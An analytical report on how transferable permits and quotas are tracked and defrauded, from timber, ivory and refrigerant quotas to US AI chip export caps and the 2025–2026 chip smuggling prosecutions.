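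Brancalion and colleagues, in *Fake Legal Logging in the Brazilian Amazon* (2018), looked for such surpluses by comparing logging permits in the eastern Amazon with Brazil's national forest inventory. The permits showed far more of the most valuable species than expected from the inventory. Loggers choose rich patches of forest, which could explain the difference, so the researchers also checked sites on the ground. They confirmed fraud for the most valuable species. Some of the listed trees did not exist, and others belonged to cheaper species.

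Even if the electronic system deducts every credit on use and rejects every duplicate after this point, the surplus 20 cubic metres will still pass, because no one independent checked the stock when the state issued the permit.

### Ivory papers that outlast the ivory

Japan requires owners to register whole elephant tusks before selling them, and a registration card goes with each tusk. An owner who has the tusk carved is supposed to return the card so that it can be cancelled. The system relies on him to do this, even though he could profit by keeping the card and presenting it with an unregistered tusk of similar size and weight.

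Hong Kong had a looser arrangement until it ended most of its ivory trade at the end of 2021. Its licences for commercial stock recorded weight but did not identify each carving. A dealer who sold ten kilograms without reporting the sale could buy ten kilograms of smuggled ivory and still match his licence. Campaign groups including WWF accused dealers of topping up their stocks this way.

### Refrigerant quotas in the European Union

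Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, and many warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Since 2015 the European Union has limited first sales of HFCs on its market by producers and importers. It measures their quotas in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which is the weight of a gas multiplied by its warming effect relative to carbon dioxide. A tonne of HFC-134a, with a factor of 1,430, uses 1,430 tonnes of quota. This unit makes different gases comparable, but a total doesn't identify the gases it covers, just as a total of computing power doesn't identify the chips.

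The EU gave the quotas away, although they made the gas several times more expensive inside the EU than outside. Most went to companies in proportion to their past sales, and about 11% went into a reserve for newcomers and companies that wanted to expand. At first a newcomer needed little more than a tax number to register. The number of quota holders grew more than twentyfold between 2012 and 2019, and some owners applied through several companies.

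The total quota in 2018 was 101.2 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, so the reserve was about 11 million. If officials divided that equally among 2,000 applicants, each would receive roughly 5,500 tonnes, enough for less than four tonnes of HFC-134a. A genuine dealer can do little with that amount, but a speculator could get ten shares by filing the paperwork for ten companies.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/661* (2019) required fuller details of each company's identity and address. By 2021, the number of quota holders had fallen by a third. But officials then had to check each year whether applicants had the same owner, which delayed quotas for everyone.

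Smuggling was a separate problem. EIA calculated that HFC imports in 2018 exceeded the available quota by 16.3 million tonnes, or 16%. According to the Cooling Post, a trade news site, an association of gas producers put illegal imports at up to 33% of the quota. The association also complained that a new company could import too much and then shut down to escape the consequences. Estimates this high tend to count every mismatch in trade statistics as smuggling, but rerouted shipments and errors in export data may explain some of them. Smuggling also does not explain why companies reported 2,557 tonnes more bulk imports to the HFC registry in 2016 than customs recorded.

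Customs officers had no automatic way to check a shipment against the importer's remaining quota, so importers could exceed their quotas even with goods they declared openly. Gas entering in transit to another country needed no quota, and officials struggled to tell whether anyone sold it on the way.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/573* (2024) addresses most of these faults:

- Companies pay for quota, at €3 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent according to WiseTech Academy's *EU strengthens controls of fluorinated gases in international trade operations*.
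- Officials treat companies with the same beneficial owner as one applicant and accept only one company at each address.
- Only companies with a record of past sales may transfer quota, so a newcomer cannot register merely to resell its share.
- An electronic link between the quota registry and customs will check each shipment in real time.
- Non-refillable cylinders, which smugglers favour, are illegal except for laboratory use.

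The fee would cost the speculator in the example €16,500 per share. It deters him only if he cannot resell the gas at a price that covers the fee, so the limits on applicants and transfers probably matter more. Companies can transfer quota only inside the registry, according to the European Commission's *F-gas Portal*, so an emailed certificate is not enough. The customs link will detect an importer who declares too much, but not gas that nobody declares. It tracks only quantities, because the regulation leaves methods for tracing the gas itself to later rules.

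Quota holders can authorise companies that import air conditioners already filled with gas to count that gas against the holder's quota, and importers can save these authorisations for later years. Refindustry, another trade site, reports that the stock of saved authorisations had shrunk by 28% since 2020 but was still more than five times the imports of such equipment in 2024. Saving authorisations is lawful and helps companies plan, but it also means that a lower limit may not reduce imports in the same year.

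### The American ruling on QR codes

The United States chose a similar limit on HFCs and planned to track each container. Congress passed a law in 2020 that cuts production and consumption in steps to 15% of earlier levels by 2036. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues annual allowances, which companies may buy and sell. In 2021 the agency added a rule requiring every container to carry a QR code linked to a record of its lawful origin. Importers and producers would have had to start using the codes in 2025, and companies that refill cylinders in 2026. By 2027, buying or selling a container without a code would have been illegal. A second rule would have banned disposable cylinders.

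Trade associations sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down both rules in *Heating, Air Conditioning & Refrigeration Distributors International v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2023). The dispute was over a provision that EPA "shall ensure" that the country stays within the annual limit. EPA read this as authority to take any additional measure needed to meet the limit, but two of the three judges read it as a formula for calculating the limit. They pointed out that Congress had listed the agency's tools elsewhere in the law, including tradable allowances, audits and reports, without mentioning QR codes or cylinders.

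Judge Pillard disagreed, arguing that a duty to ensure a result includes the power to make the rules necessary for it. She found it hard to see how EPA could ensure the result without trackable containers. The codes would have been especially useful against illegal production inside the United States, since that gas doesn't go through customs. She cited a European survey in which 72% of companies had seen or been offered gas in disposable cylinders, which were already illegal there.

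Cost played a part in the majority's reasoning, but the large figures, from $441 million to $2 billion, were for replacing the cylinders. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2024), which removed both rules from the regulations, puts the expected cost of tracking at $7.8 million a year. The industry's practical objection was that tracking was unnecessary. EHS Daily Advisor (2023) quotes a distributors' association, which noted that in 2022 EPA and customs had stopped illegal gas equivalent to 889,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide without using tracking codes. This shows that ordinary inspections catch some smugglers, but not how much gas the inspections miss.

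Brookings' *Court limits technology use in climate protection case* describes the two rules as essential to the federal effort against smuggling. The court found that an agency's clear power to limit a quantity and issue tradable allowances did not give it power to follow each container through later sales. It did not say that tracking was a bad policy or that Congress could not order it. A government that wants to track chips after delivery would be wise to write that power into law explicitly before companies spend money on the system.

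### The economic case for trading

Despite these failures, economists do not conclude that permit sales should be banned. Officials who allocate permits do not know who needs them most, and needs change during the year. Suppose two factories must together cut their pollution by one ton, which would cost one factory $200 and the other $600. An official who picks the wrong factory wastes $400. If the factories can trade, the higher-cost factory will pay the other to make the cut, and both gain without any extra pollution. Trading also gives a company that runs short of permits a lawful alternative to smuggling.

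A ban on transfers may only hide the trade, because holders still have reasons to sell and can rent out their name, their factory or the company itself. The record then shows only the original holder, so officials know less than they would if sales were allowed.

The US market for sulphur dioxide allowances is the best evidence for this view. In 1990 Congress limited power plants' emissions of the gas, which causes acid rain, and ordered EPA to create a system for tracking allowances. Each allowance covered one ton and had a serial number. Monitors in the smokestacks measured what the plants emitted, and after the end of each year EPA deducted that many allowances from each plant's account. A plant with too few allowances paid an automatic fine and lost allowances from the next year. By 2010 emissions were well below the final limit. Cheaper low-sulphur coal and other pollution rules contributed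 to this, but the records remained reliable while companies traded millions of allowances.

That system had an advantage over most licensing regimes because power plants stay in place and monitors in their chimneys measure the emissions that the allowances cover. But timber, gas cylinders and chips move, and the people who report on them often profit from reporting wrong numbers.

### Fraud in the carbon registries

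The EU's market for carbon dioxide allowances also uses electronic registries, and criminals attacked it in several ways. In 2008 and 2009 they bought allowances free of value-added tax in one country, sold them with tax added in another, and disappeared without paying the tax. Europol, the EU's police agency, put the loss at about €5 billion. The fraud created no extra allowances, and the registries recorded each transfer correctly.

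In January 2011 thieves broke into accounts and moved allowances out of several national registries. The European Commission suspended transfers across the whole system while governments improved security. The total number of allowances again stayed the same, but honest buyers could no longer be sure they owned what they had paid for. The EU later moved the accounts into one registry and introduced delays that give owners time to stop suspicious transfers. A central registry makes records consistent, but one security failure can halt the entire market.

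A case from Hungary came closer to breaking the limit. European companies could cover some of their emissions with international carbon credits, and in 2010 Hungary's government resold credits that companies had already handed in. International rules allowed this as long as nobody used the credits in the European market again. Some appeared on an exchange in Paris, which suspended trading. The credits had serial numbers and a complete history, but handing them in had not cancelled them for every purpose. The European Commission changed the rules to prevent a repeat.

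Registries can also contain credits for goods that never existed. In 2012 a jury in Maryland convicted a man who had sold about $9 million of renewable fuel credits for biodiesel he had never made. The credits were EPA identification numbers, which Judge Pillard cited as evidence that the agency knew how to run a tracking system. Like the imaginary ipê trees, they were false from the day they entered the system, and each later transfer, though accurately recorded, carried the error forward.

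These cases support the economists' view of transfer. In most of them, trading moved permits between holders without increasing the total. The limit was at risk when somebody issued a permit with no valid basis or failed to cancel one after use, and both can happen even when permits cannot be sold.

### Making a transferable permit safe

In the safest design, the registry entry is the permit and a printed copy only describes it. Suppose company A sells quota for 100 tonnes to company B. The registry subtracts 100 from A's account as it adds 100 to B's, so they cannot both use the same quota. When B imports 60 tonnes, customs deducts 60 from its account before releasing the goods. The unused 40 expire at the end of the year. If B later shows an old certificate for 100 tonnes, the officer checks the account and finds nothing left.

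This leaves B free to declare 60 tonnes when the ship carries 90, so someone has to weigh the cargo. That person should not work for B or depend on its fees. The same goes for whoever counts the trees or checks the factory before the government issues a permit. Checking a random sample can be enough if the penalty is large compared with the value of the permit, but in Europe some fines for HFC smuggling were smaller than the profit.

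Officials also need to know who owns each applicant, preferably before they distribute any quota. The EU found that checking thousands of small companies every year is slow. A fee or a minimum trading history reduces the number of companies to check, but either makes it harder for honest newcomers to enter the market. When permits expire, companies can lose unused ones because a delivery is late, so a short grace period may be worth the extra risk.

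Whether goods need serial numbers depends on how long they last. A sulphur allowance is used up when the ton of pollution it covers is emitted, and nobody can resell that pollution. But refrigerant can sit in a cylinder for years, and a chip can pass through several owners after its export licence has been used. A registry that settles every transfer of permits does not show where these longer-lasting goods went next.

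## Chip licences and country allocations, 2022 to 2025

When the United States began restricting AI chips in October 2022, it set no quota. Exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to China, or to certain companies on the Entity List (a US list of foreign organisations under special restrictions), and BIS considered each application separately. In October 2023, BIS added countries of concern. According to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS also began requiring a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia.

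After that, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to buy the chips, but a Singaporean company without a Chinese parent did not. BIS might therefore have a full application for 100 chips bound for Shanghai and none for 10,000 bound for Singapore. If the 10,000 later moved on to China, BIS had no licence file to start tracing them from.

### What exporters told BIS

CustomsMobile's *Unique Application and Submission Requirements*, a copy of the special instructions for applicants, shows that the application form has boxes for the ultimate consignee's name and address, the end use, and the quantity, value and description of the goods. BIS asks for unique identifiers in some trades. For example, an applicant sending equipment to a large ship under construction has to give the ship's hull number, if it is known. In the instructions it added for AI chips in January 2025,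 BIS asks for a purchase order and the total TPP of each item, but not for serial numbers.

Exporters also declare shipments electronically when goods leave the United States. These declarations help less with tracing AI chips than with tracing most American goods, because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones. A chip can go straight from Taiwan to Singapore without anyone filing an American export declaration, even though US rules apply to the chip.

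Sellers using the licence exception that required 25 days' notice sent BIS a description of the chip. In January 2025 BIS began requiring them also to list the buyer's other approvals from the past 12 months and to state whether the chips would join a computing cluster, how much computing power the finished cluster would have, and whether outsiders would use it. With this information, a reviewer can see when several modest purchases are for the same large data centre.

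BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule published the same month, applied to companies that make and package chips. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) explains that BIS would presume an advanced chip was controlled unless a company it trusted had designed it, or a qualifying factory or packaging company attested to its approximate number of transistors and whether it contained high-bandwidth memory. This makes it harder to pass off a powerful chip as a weak one, but the attestation does not help anyone tell two chips of the same model apart later, because they have the same number of transistors.

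### What stayed in company files

Companies keep most of the detail about a sale in their own records. Part 762 of the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules for exports of sensitive goods, sets out which records they must keep. The list in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Records to be retained* includes contracts, correspondence, notes, financial records and account books. Some of these records probably identify individual chips, since sellers need serial numbers for warranties. BIS can ask to inspect the records, but only if it knows which company has them.

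BIS's *Period of retention* requires companies to keep these records for five years from the latest of several events, including the export, the end of the transaction, and any re-export, transfer or diversion that the company knows about. Suppose an exporter ships a chip on 1 March 2023 and the transaction ends that day. If it hears nothing more, it can discard the records in March 2028. If it learns in June 2026 that the buyer has resold the chip, it must keep them until June 2031. Exporters can therefore have a shorter duty if they never ask what happened to their chips.

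A separate Census Bureau rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents*, requires everyone involved in an export, including the carrier, to keep records for five years. That period always runs from the date of export. Neither rule's retention period depends on how long the chip remains in use.

### Licences that nobody used

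In 2021 the Commerce Department said that exporters used only about half of the licences it granted, and that licences usually ran for four years. The figure covered all kinds of licences, not just those for chips, and exporters may have shipped more or less than half of the licensed goods. Still, if the department granted ten licences for 1,000 chips each and exporters used only five of them, in full, the licences would total 10,000 chips but only 5,000 would have shipped. Exporters could also use a licence as late as its fourth year, so the department could not assume that an unused one would stay unused.

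Before 2025, this mainly made the statistics harder to interpret. An unused licence didn't reduce what anyone else could get, because there was no limit on the total. The AI Diffusion Rule would have changed that.

### The cap of 790 million

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. The rule extended the licence requirement for the most advanced chips to the whole world and sorted destinations into three groups, which lawyers call tiers.

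The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based in the tier could generally buy chips for use there without a licence. To do so, they had to certify that they would not pass the chips to prohibited users or rent them to companies from outside the tier for training the most advanced AI models. BIS kept its existing restrictions on Macau and countries under a US arms embargo.

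Everyone else was in the middle tier. Each country there had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined. BIS would presume that it should approve licences until a country reached this total, and would then refuse them. Using the H200's TPP of 15,832:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 49,898 whole chips

Perkins Coie, a law firm, likewise gives a figure of roughly 50,000 high-end chips, but the number depends heavily on the chip model. A country could have 164,583 chips that just reach the control threshold of 4,800, or about 25,000 of a future chip twice as powerful as the H200.

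BIS could raise a country's allocation by up to 100% if the country's government promised to protect the chips. *Artificial Intelligence Authorization Countries* (2025), published by BIS, has a heading for countries that had made this promise, but no countries are listed under it. The list was still empty in July 2025, according to CustomsMobile's copy.

### Data centres with their own limits

A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a validated end user, meaning an operator whose security BIS had checked in advance. These companies had limits separate from the country's allocation. The owner of the chips had to apply, and if a different company operated them, both needed the status.

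A national validated end user received its own limit in each country where it was approved. The limit was cumulative and rose over time, and several such companies could operate in the same country.

| Limit | TPP | H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-tier country, all licences 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,898 |
| The same country with the maximum increase | 1,580,000,000 | 99,797 |
| One national validated end user in one country, first quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 39,982 |
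| The same company, last quarter of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 99,955 |
| The same company, last quarter of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 269,880 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,858 |
| One buyer's small orders in a calendar year | 26,900,000 | 1,699 |

Dividing each company limit by 15,825 gives exactly a round number, such as 40,000, 100,000 or 320,000, so BIS probably started with a number of chips and multiplied it by the TPP of a typical chip. It described the resulting clusters as about 12 months behind what developers would need for the most advanced models. By 2027, a single approved company could have had more than six times as many chips as all the ordinary licence holders in the same country combined.

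A universal validated end user had to have its headquarters in the top tier, and one authorisation let it build data centres in most of the world. Its limits were shares of its own computing power:

- no more than 25% outside the top tier;
- no more than 7% in any one country outside the top tier;
- for American companies, no more than 50% outside the United States.

An American company with the equivalent of a million H200s could therefore place 250,000 of them in the middle tier, with at most 70,000 in any one country, so it would need at least four countries to use the whole 25%. The company's total included the chips of all its parent companies and subsidiaries.

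Checking these shares requires a current worldwide inventory of the whole corporate group's chips. Retiring chips at home can also raise the share held abroad. If the company scrapped 100,000 old chips in Texas, its 70,000 chips in one foreign country would rise from 7% to 7.8% of its total. BIS prohibited transferring or installing more than the permitted share, so the company could probably keep the 70,000 chips but not add any.

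### The exception for small orders

A university or start-up that wanted a few hundred chips did not need a licence. Under BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, one buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, or 1,699 H200s. The limit applied to each ultimate parent company and covered purchases from all sellers, so a group couldn't raise its limit by ordering through subsidiaries. According to BIS's *New BIS License Type C75* (2025), a notice to exporters, sales through distributors did not qualify. Shipments from the United States under the exception had their own code in the electronic declaration system.

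The buyer had to track its own total, because a seller does not know what the buyer has ordered from other sellers. Before shipment, the buyer certified that it had not yet received 26.9 million TPP that year, and the seller sent BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of the shipment. The buyer also had to tell BIS when it reached the limit.

As worded in the regulation, this certificate covers only what the buyer has already received, although BIS's explanation of the rule said the buyer must also certify that the new order would not take it over the annual limit. A company that had received nothing could therefore order 1,000 H200s from each of three sellers on the same day and truthfully sign all three certificates, even though the combined 3,000 chips would put it over the limit.

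BIS could have caught some of this by comparing its emails. Sellers had to notify it before sending a shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 202 H200s), and presumably before sending a larger one. For smaller shipments, the certificate needed only a general description of the goods, not a quantity, so BIS would have had to look for the quantity in an export declaration, if there was one.

### Keeping one country's account

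Each seller knew only its own sales, so BIS had to track the total for each country. It planned to take the figures from purchase orders in licence applications and publish the totals. Under eCFR's *Regional stability*, the government's online copy of the relevant regulation, BIS adds up the TPP it has licensed to each destination since the start of 2025, whether or not the chips have shipped.

BIS tried to keep the number of chips licensed close to the number exported. It would generally license no more than the quantity on the purchase order, and licences for these chips would normally last one year instead of four. But the buyer could make the order conditional on the licence, and even a firm order can fall through. BIS did not say whether it would return the unused part of an expired licence to the country's allocation.

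BIS addressed what happens to chips after delivery only in the preamble, the explanation printed before the regulation. It wrote that chips would no longer count towards the allocation after "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale". The method in the regulation has no such deduction, and BIS did not explain who should report a lost chip or what proof it would accept.

The following hypothetical account for a middle-tier country, in H200s, shows how far apart the totals could drift.

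| Event | Licences added up | With the preamble's deductions | Chips in the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller A gets a licence for 20,000 and ships 10,000 to operator P | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Seller B gets a licence for 15,000 and ships them all to operator Q | 35,000 | 35,000 | 25,000 |
| Ten unrelated companies each buy 1,600 as small orders | 35,000 | 35,000 | 41,000 |
| P gets a licence to resell 3,000 to Q | 38,000 | 35,000 | 41,000 |
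| Q scraps 2,000 broken chips | 38,000 | 33,000 | 39,000 |

The small orders do not appear in the first two totals because BIS did not license them. The resale needs a licence because the requirement also covered transfers within a country. If BIS counts that licence without removing the original 3,000, it counts the same chips twice.

Now seller C applies to export another 14,000. The country has room for 11,898 under the regulation's method and 16,898 with the preamble's deductions. The order would therefore exceed the allocation under the regulation's method, but BIS would presume approval of all of it under the preamble's. BIS did not explain whether an exporter whose order exceeded the limit could get a licence for the part within it.

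Deducting resold chips from a country's total makes sense only if the chips go abroad, and the destination should then add them to its own total. If P sells 3,000 chips to a neighbour in the same city, the country still has them. Deducting lost chips is reasonable when a chip burns out but harmful when somebody steals it, because the country can then import a replacement while the stolen chip keeps working elsewhere. An operator could sell 500 chips to a smuggler, report them lost and apply to replace them.

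The same rule set a better record-keeping standard for companies that made or stored chips. They could use another licence exception if they recorded how many controlled items entered and left each facility and updated the records at least every six months. Applying this requirement to data centres would have produced a count of items received and sent out to compare with the licences.

The date from which exports counted toward the cap was also uncertain. An early copy of BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives 1 January 2025, and a later copy gives 13 January. Companies could keep shipping to countries such as Singapore without a licence until 15 May. BIS wrote that exports would count from the rule's effective date in January, but under the regulation's method, shipments made without a licence did not count. Buyers therefore had four months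 to build up stock outside the cap.

### The arguments over country caps

BIS restricted even small chip sales to countries of concern because a foreign army might benefit from a few chips. But training the most advanced models takes large clusters, so BIS thought it could use allocations to let most countries have enough chips for ordinary uses while keeping the largest clusters in places it trusted. To justify the policy, BIS also cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was needed. Requiring licences everywhere would at least let BIS see where the chips were going and who was buying them.

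A cap also limits the damage when officials cannot tell honest buyers from dishonest ones. If every chip licensed to a middle-tier country went to smugglers, they would get 49,898 H200s and no more under licence. This is an advantage over deciding each sale separately, since a hundred applications can each look harmless. The prospect of a much higher limit also gave operators a reason to accept security checks.

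The small-order exception weakened this protection. Ten unrelated companies that each bought 1,699 H200s a year for three years would together have 50,970, more than the whole country's allocation. A smuggler could arrange this with ten shell companies whose recorded owners were unconnected. The European Union had seen the same trick used on its refrigerant quotas. BIS counted orders by parent company but did not require small buyers to register before ordering.

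Tightening the exception would have added to the burden on honest buyers, which critics already had reason to worry about. A laboratory that normally bought its servers from a distributor would have had to buy directly to use the exception, or else obtain a licence. BIS expected the rule to produce only 800 more submissions. At its estimate of 29.6 minutes per licence application, these would have taken exporters under 400 hours in total. That figure covers only filling in forms, and security measures, legal advice and waiting for permission would have been a larger burden.

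The ranking of countries is harder to defend. The top tier included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members and left out several NATO allies of the United States, including Poland, Portugal and Greece. A company moving 2,000 H200s from Germany to Poland would have needed an American licence or validated status, although there is no customs border between the two countries. Every middle-tier country also started with the same allocation, so under ordinary licences India could receive no more than Malta.

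Neither country was limited to 49,898, since its government could negotiate an increase and its companies could apply for their own limits. These options make the country total much less important. Most of the chips in a large market would probably have gone to validated companies, and BIS would have depended on those companies' inventories to know where the chips were. The national cap would have governed the remaining buyers, and a smuggler among them could have avoided it by placing small orders.

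A fixed allocation also gives a company a reason to apply early for more chips than it needs. Once BIS has licensed those chips, the country may have no allocation left for competitors, even if the first company never takes delivery. The purchase-order requirement would have discouraged this. The one-year limit on licences would have too, but only if BIS returned unused amounts to the country's allocation.

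### Dropped before the deadline

In May 2025 BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement. Companies therefore never had to comply with the caps, and nobody found out whether BIS would have deducted resold chips or noticed three certificates from the same buyer. The later copy of BIS's page with the country totals lists its last update as 10 February 2025, three months before most of the rule was due to apply.

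The Diffusion Rule's text stayed in the regulations, and eCFR still showed its worldwide licence requirement and country allocations in June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the rule had also moved the 2023 licence requirement for the most advanced chips into the section containing its new worldwide requirement. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirements, exporters were unsure whether they still needed a licence to sell these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports that BIS confirmed in June 2026, 13 months after that announcement, that they did.

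## Chips diverted under valid-looking papers, 2025 and 2026

A smuggler doesn't need an export licence, real or forged, if he can pass the sale off as one that doesn't require it. In the best-documented American prosecutions of 2025 and 2026, prosecutors allege that Nvidia chips went to China without any licence, so even a complete register of licences would not have included them. The shipments relied instead on purchase orders, statements about the customer, customs declarations and photographs for auditors, which pointed to buyers in the United States or elsewhere in Asia.

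Few of the cases are over. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* cites an official count from November 2026 of 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. A guilty plea is an admission, but most of the people named below face only accusations, made in indictments or criminal complaints. Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, reports that a Chinese citizen in a California case was sentenced in June 2026 to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China.

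### Operation Gatekeeper

Operation Gatekeeper was an American investigation of a network that bought H100 and H200 chips inside the United States and sent them abroad. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas said in *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The court scheduled his sentencing for 18 February 2026. Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial in Houston, according to The Wire China.

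A sale between American companies is not an export, so the network could buy chips without applying to BIS. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), the BIS agent's sworn statement against Gong, alleges that buyers said the chips were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers in American warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with labels from an apparently fake company, and the exporters declared the goods as ordinary electrical parts.

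In this case, officials could not have matched the shipment to an authorisation, because there was no licence and the export declarations mentioned no chips. The link between the shipment and the individual chips also failed, because the boxes carried another company's name.

The logistics company that stored the goods also kept poor records. Its orders typically listed the number of pallets, their weight and their dimensions, but not their contents. But its representative had watched workers open a shipment in which everything was marked "Nvidia". In an interview on 10 May 2025, he told agents already investigating the network that 14 pallets were in a New Jersey warehouse and 26 more were on the way. Agents went there two days later and saw people changing the labels.

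Prosecutors say Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. This money was easier to trace than the chips. Although bank records cannot identify a chip, they can show that a supposed American customer is spending someone else's money. The seller could ask about the source of the funds before delivery.

The Wire China points out that many of the chips were H200s, the model the US government agreed to let into China on the day it announced the case. Since both lawful and smuggled H200s can now be in China, someone who holds a smuggled one there can more plausibly claim it was imported legally than they could in 2025.

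### The Super Micro servers

Super Micro Computer is an American company that builds servers, the computers that house AI chips. In March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang of its Taiwan office, and contractor Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to send servers to China illegally. They have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

The indictment describes a company in Southeast Asia that ordered servers as if for its own use. Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*, summarises the allegations that executives at that company gave the manufacturer false documents and that a shipping firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working copies of the servers to satisfy the manufacturer's auditors. One auditor was elsewhere,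 enjoying entertainment that the buyer had paid for, and Sun sent him photographs and videos.

The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that Sun and another broker allegedly used the same trick in a Commerce Department inspection, staging thousands of dummy servers. It also reports that surveillance cameras recorded people moving labels and serial-number stickers.

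The link between each chip and its current holder and location broke, and serial numbers alone would not have repaired it. If the manufacturer had given BIS a list of 1,000 serial numbers, an inspector could have found 1,000 servers with matching stickers while the chips were in China. A sticker identifies a chip only while it stays on that chip, just as the felt-pen marks on ivory in the 1980s worked only while officials could read them. An inspector who switched on a few servers at random would have found the copies.

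Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including obstruction of justice, according to a court filing of 9 October 2026 reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea makes it much more likely that a scheme of this kind existed, but it doesn't establish what the other two men did. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and the judge set a court date of 2 November 2026, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews' *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай*. Chang was still a fugitive in October.

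### Taiwan's 74 servers

On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, a Taiwanese port, charged nine people over servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. The accused include an Nvidia manager and two people from Super Micro. The prosecutors say 74 servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Officers stopped another 56 at Taiwan's border, which is 43% of the 130 servers the authorities know about.

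According to a prosecutors' document described in AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), company staff must visit the customer if an order exceeds eight servers. A separate order of eight, the size of the batch that went through Japan, would not require a visit. BIS's abandoned exception for small orders had a similar weakness, although its limit applied to a buyer's total purchases over a year.

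The visits also depend on the honesty of people who work for the seller. Prosecutors call the Nvidia manager the key figure in the case and say he authorised the release of the chips. Some of the other defendants allegedly created fake websites and falsified information about the sales. If the accusations are true, the paperwork named the wrong holder even before the chips were delivered, because the listed customer was never going to keep them. In that case, a check by someone outside the company would have been more useful than another form.

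Super Micro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees. The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* reports that Taiwan has not accused Nvidia of wrongdoing, and that the manager's indictment may be the first known legal action against an Nvidia employee over smuggling.

Sending these servers to China in breach of American rules is not a crime in Taiwan, according to CNA's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case*. Prosecutors therefore charged eight of the nine with breach of trust and forging documents, and three with embezzlement. An exporter who told the truth on every form might have broken American law without committing any of these offences. Two defendants have confessed to all charges, but no court had convicted anyone when prosecutors announced the case.

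### Megaspeed

The American authorities have disclosed no charges against Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, and have not established that it diverted any chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. The case matters because officials have spent so long trying to determine whether the company still has the chips it bought, which they could check quickly with good records.

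Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that in May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS officials visited the company with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

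Seventeen months after the visit, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a significant risk of diversion but does not say diversion occurred. This is a reasonable use of the list, since BIS doesn't need a conviction to refuse licences for further sales to a company.

Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rents space in data centres and can import AI chips without a permit, but since July 2025 it has needed one to export them. *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*, from the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, reports that the trade ministry never granted it an export permit. If its chips left Malaysia after the rule took effect, they left unlawfully, but the missing permit does not show whether any did. Exports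 before July 2025 needed no permit, so they would have left no permit record.

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country. His trade ministry was still checking with customs. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed hired an American law firm in November 2026 to count its AI chips but did not disclose how many it owns or which models.

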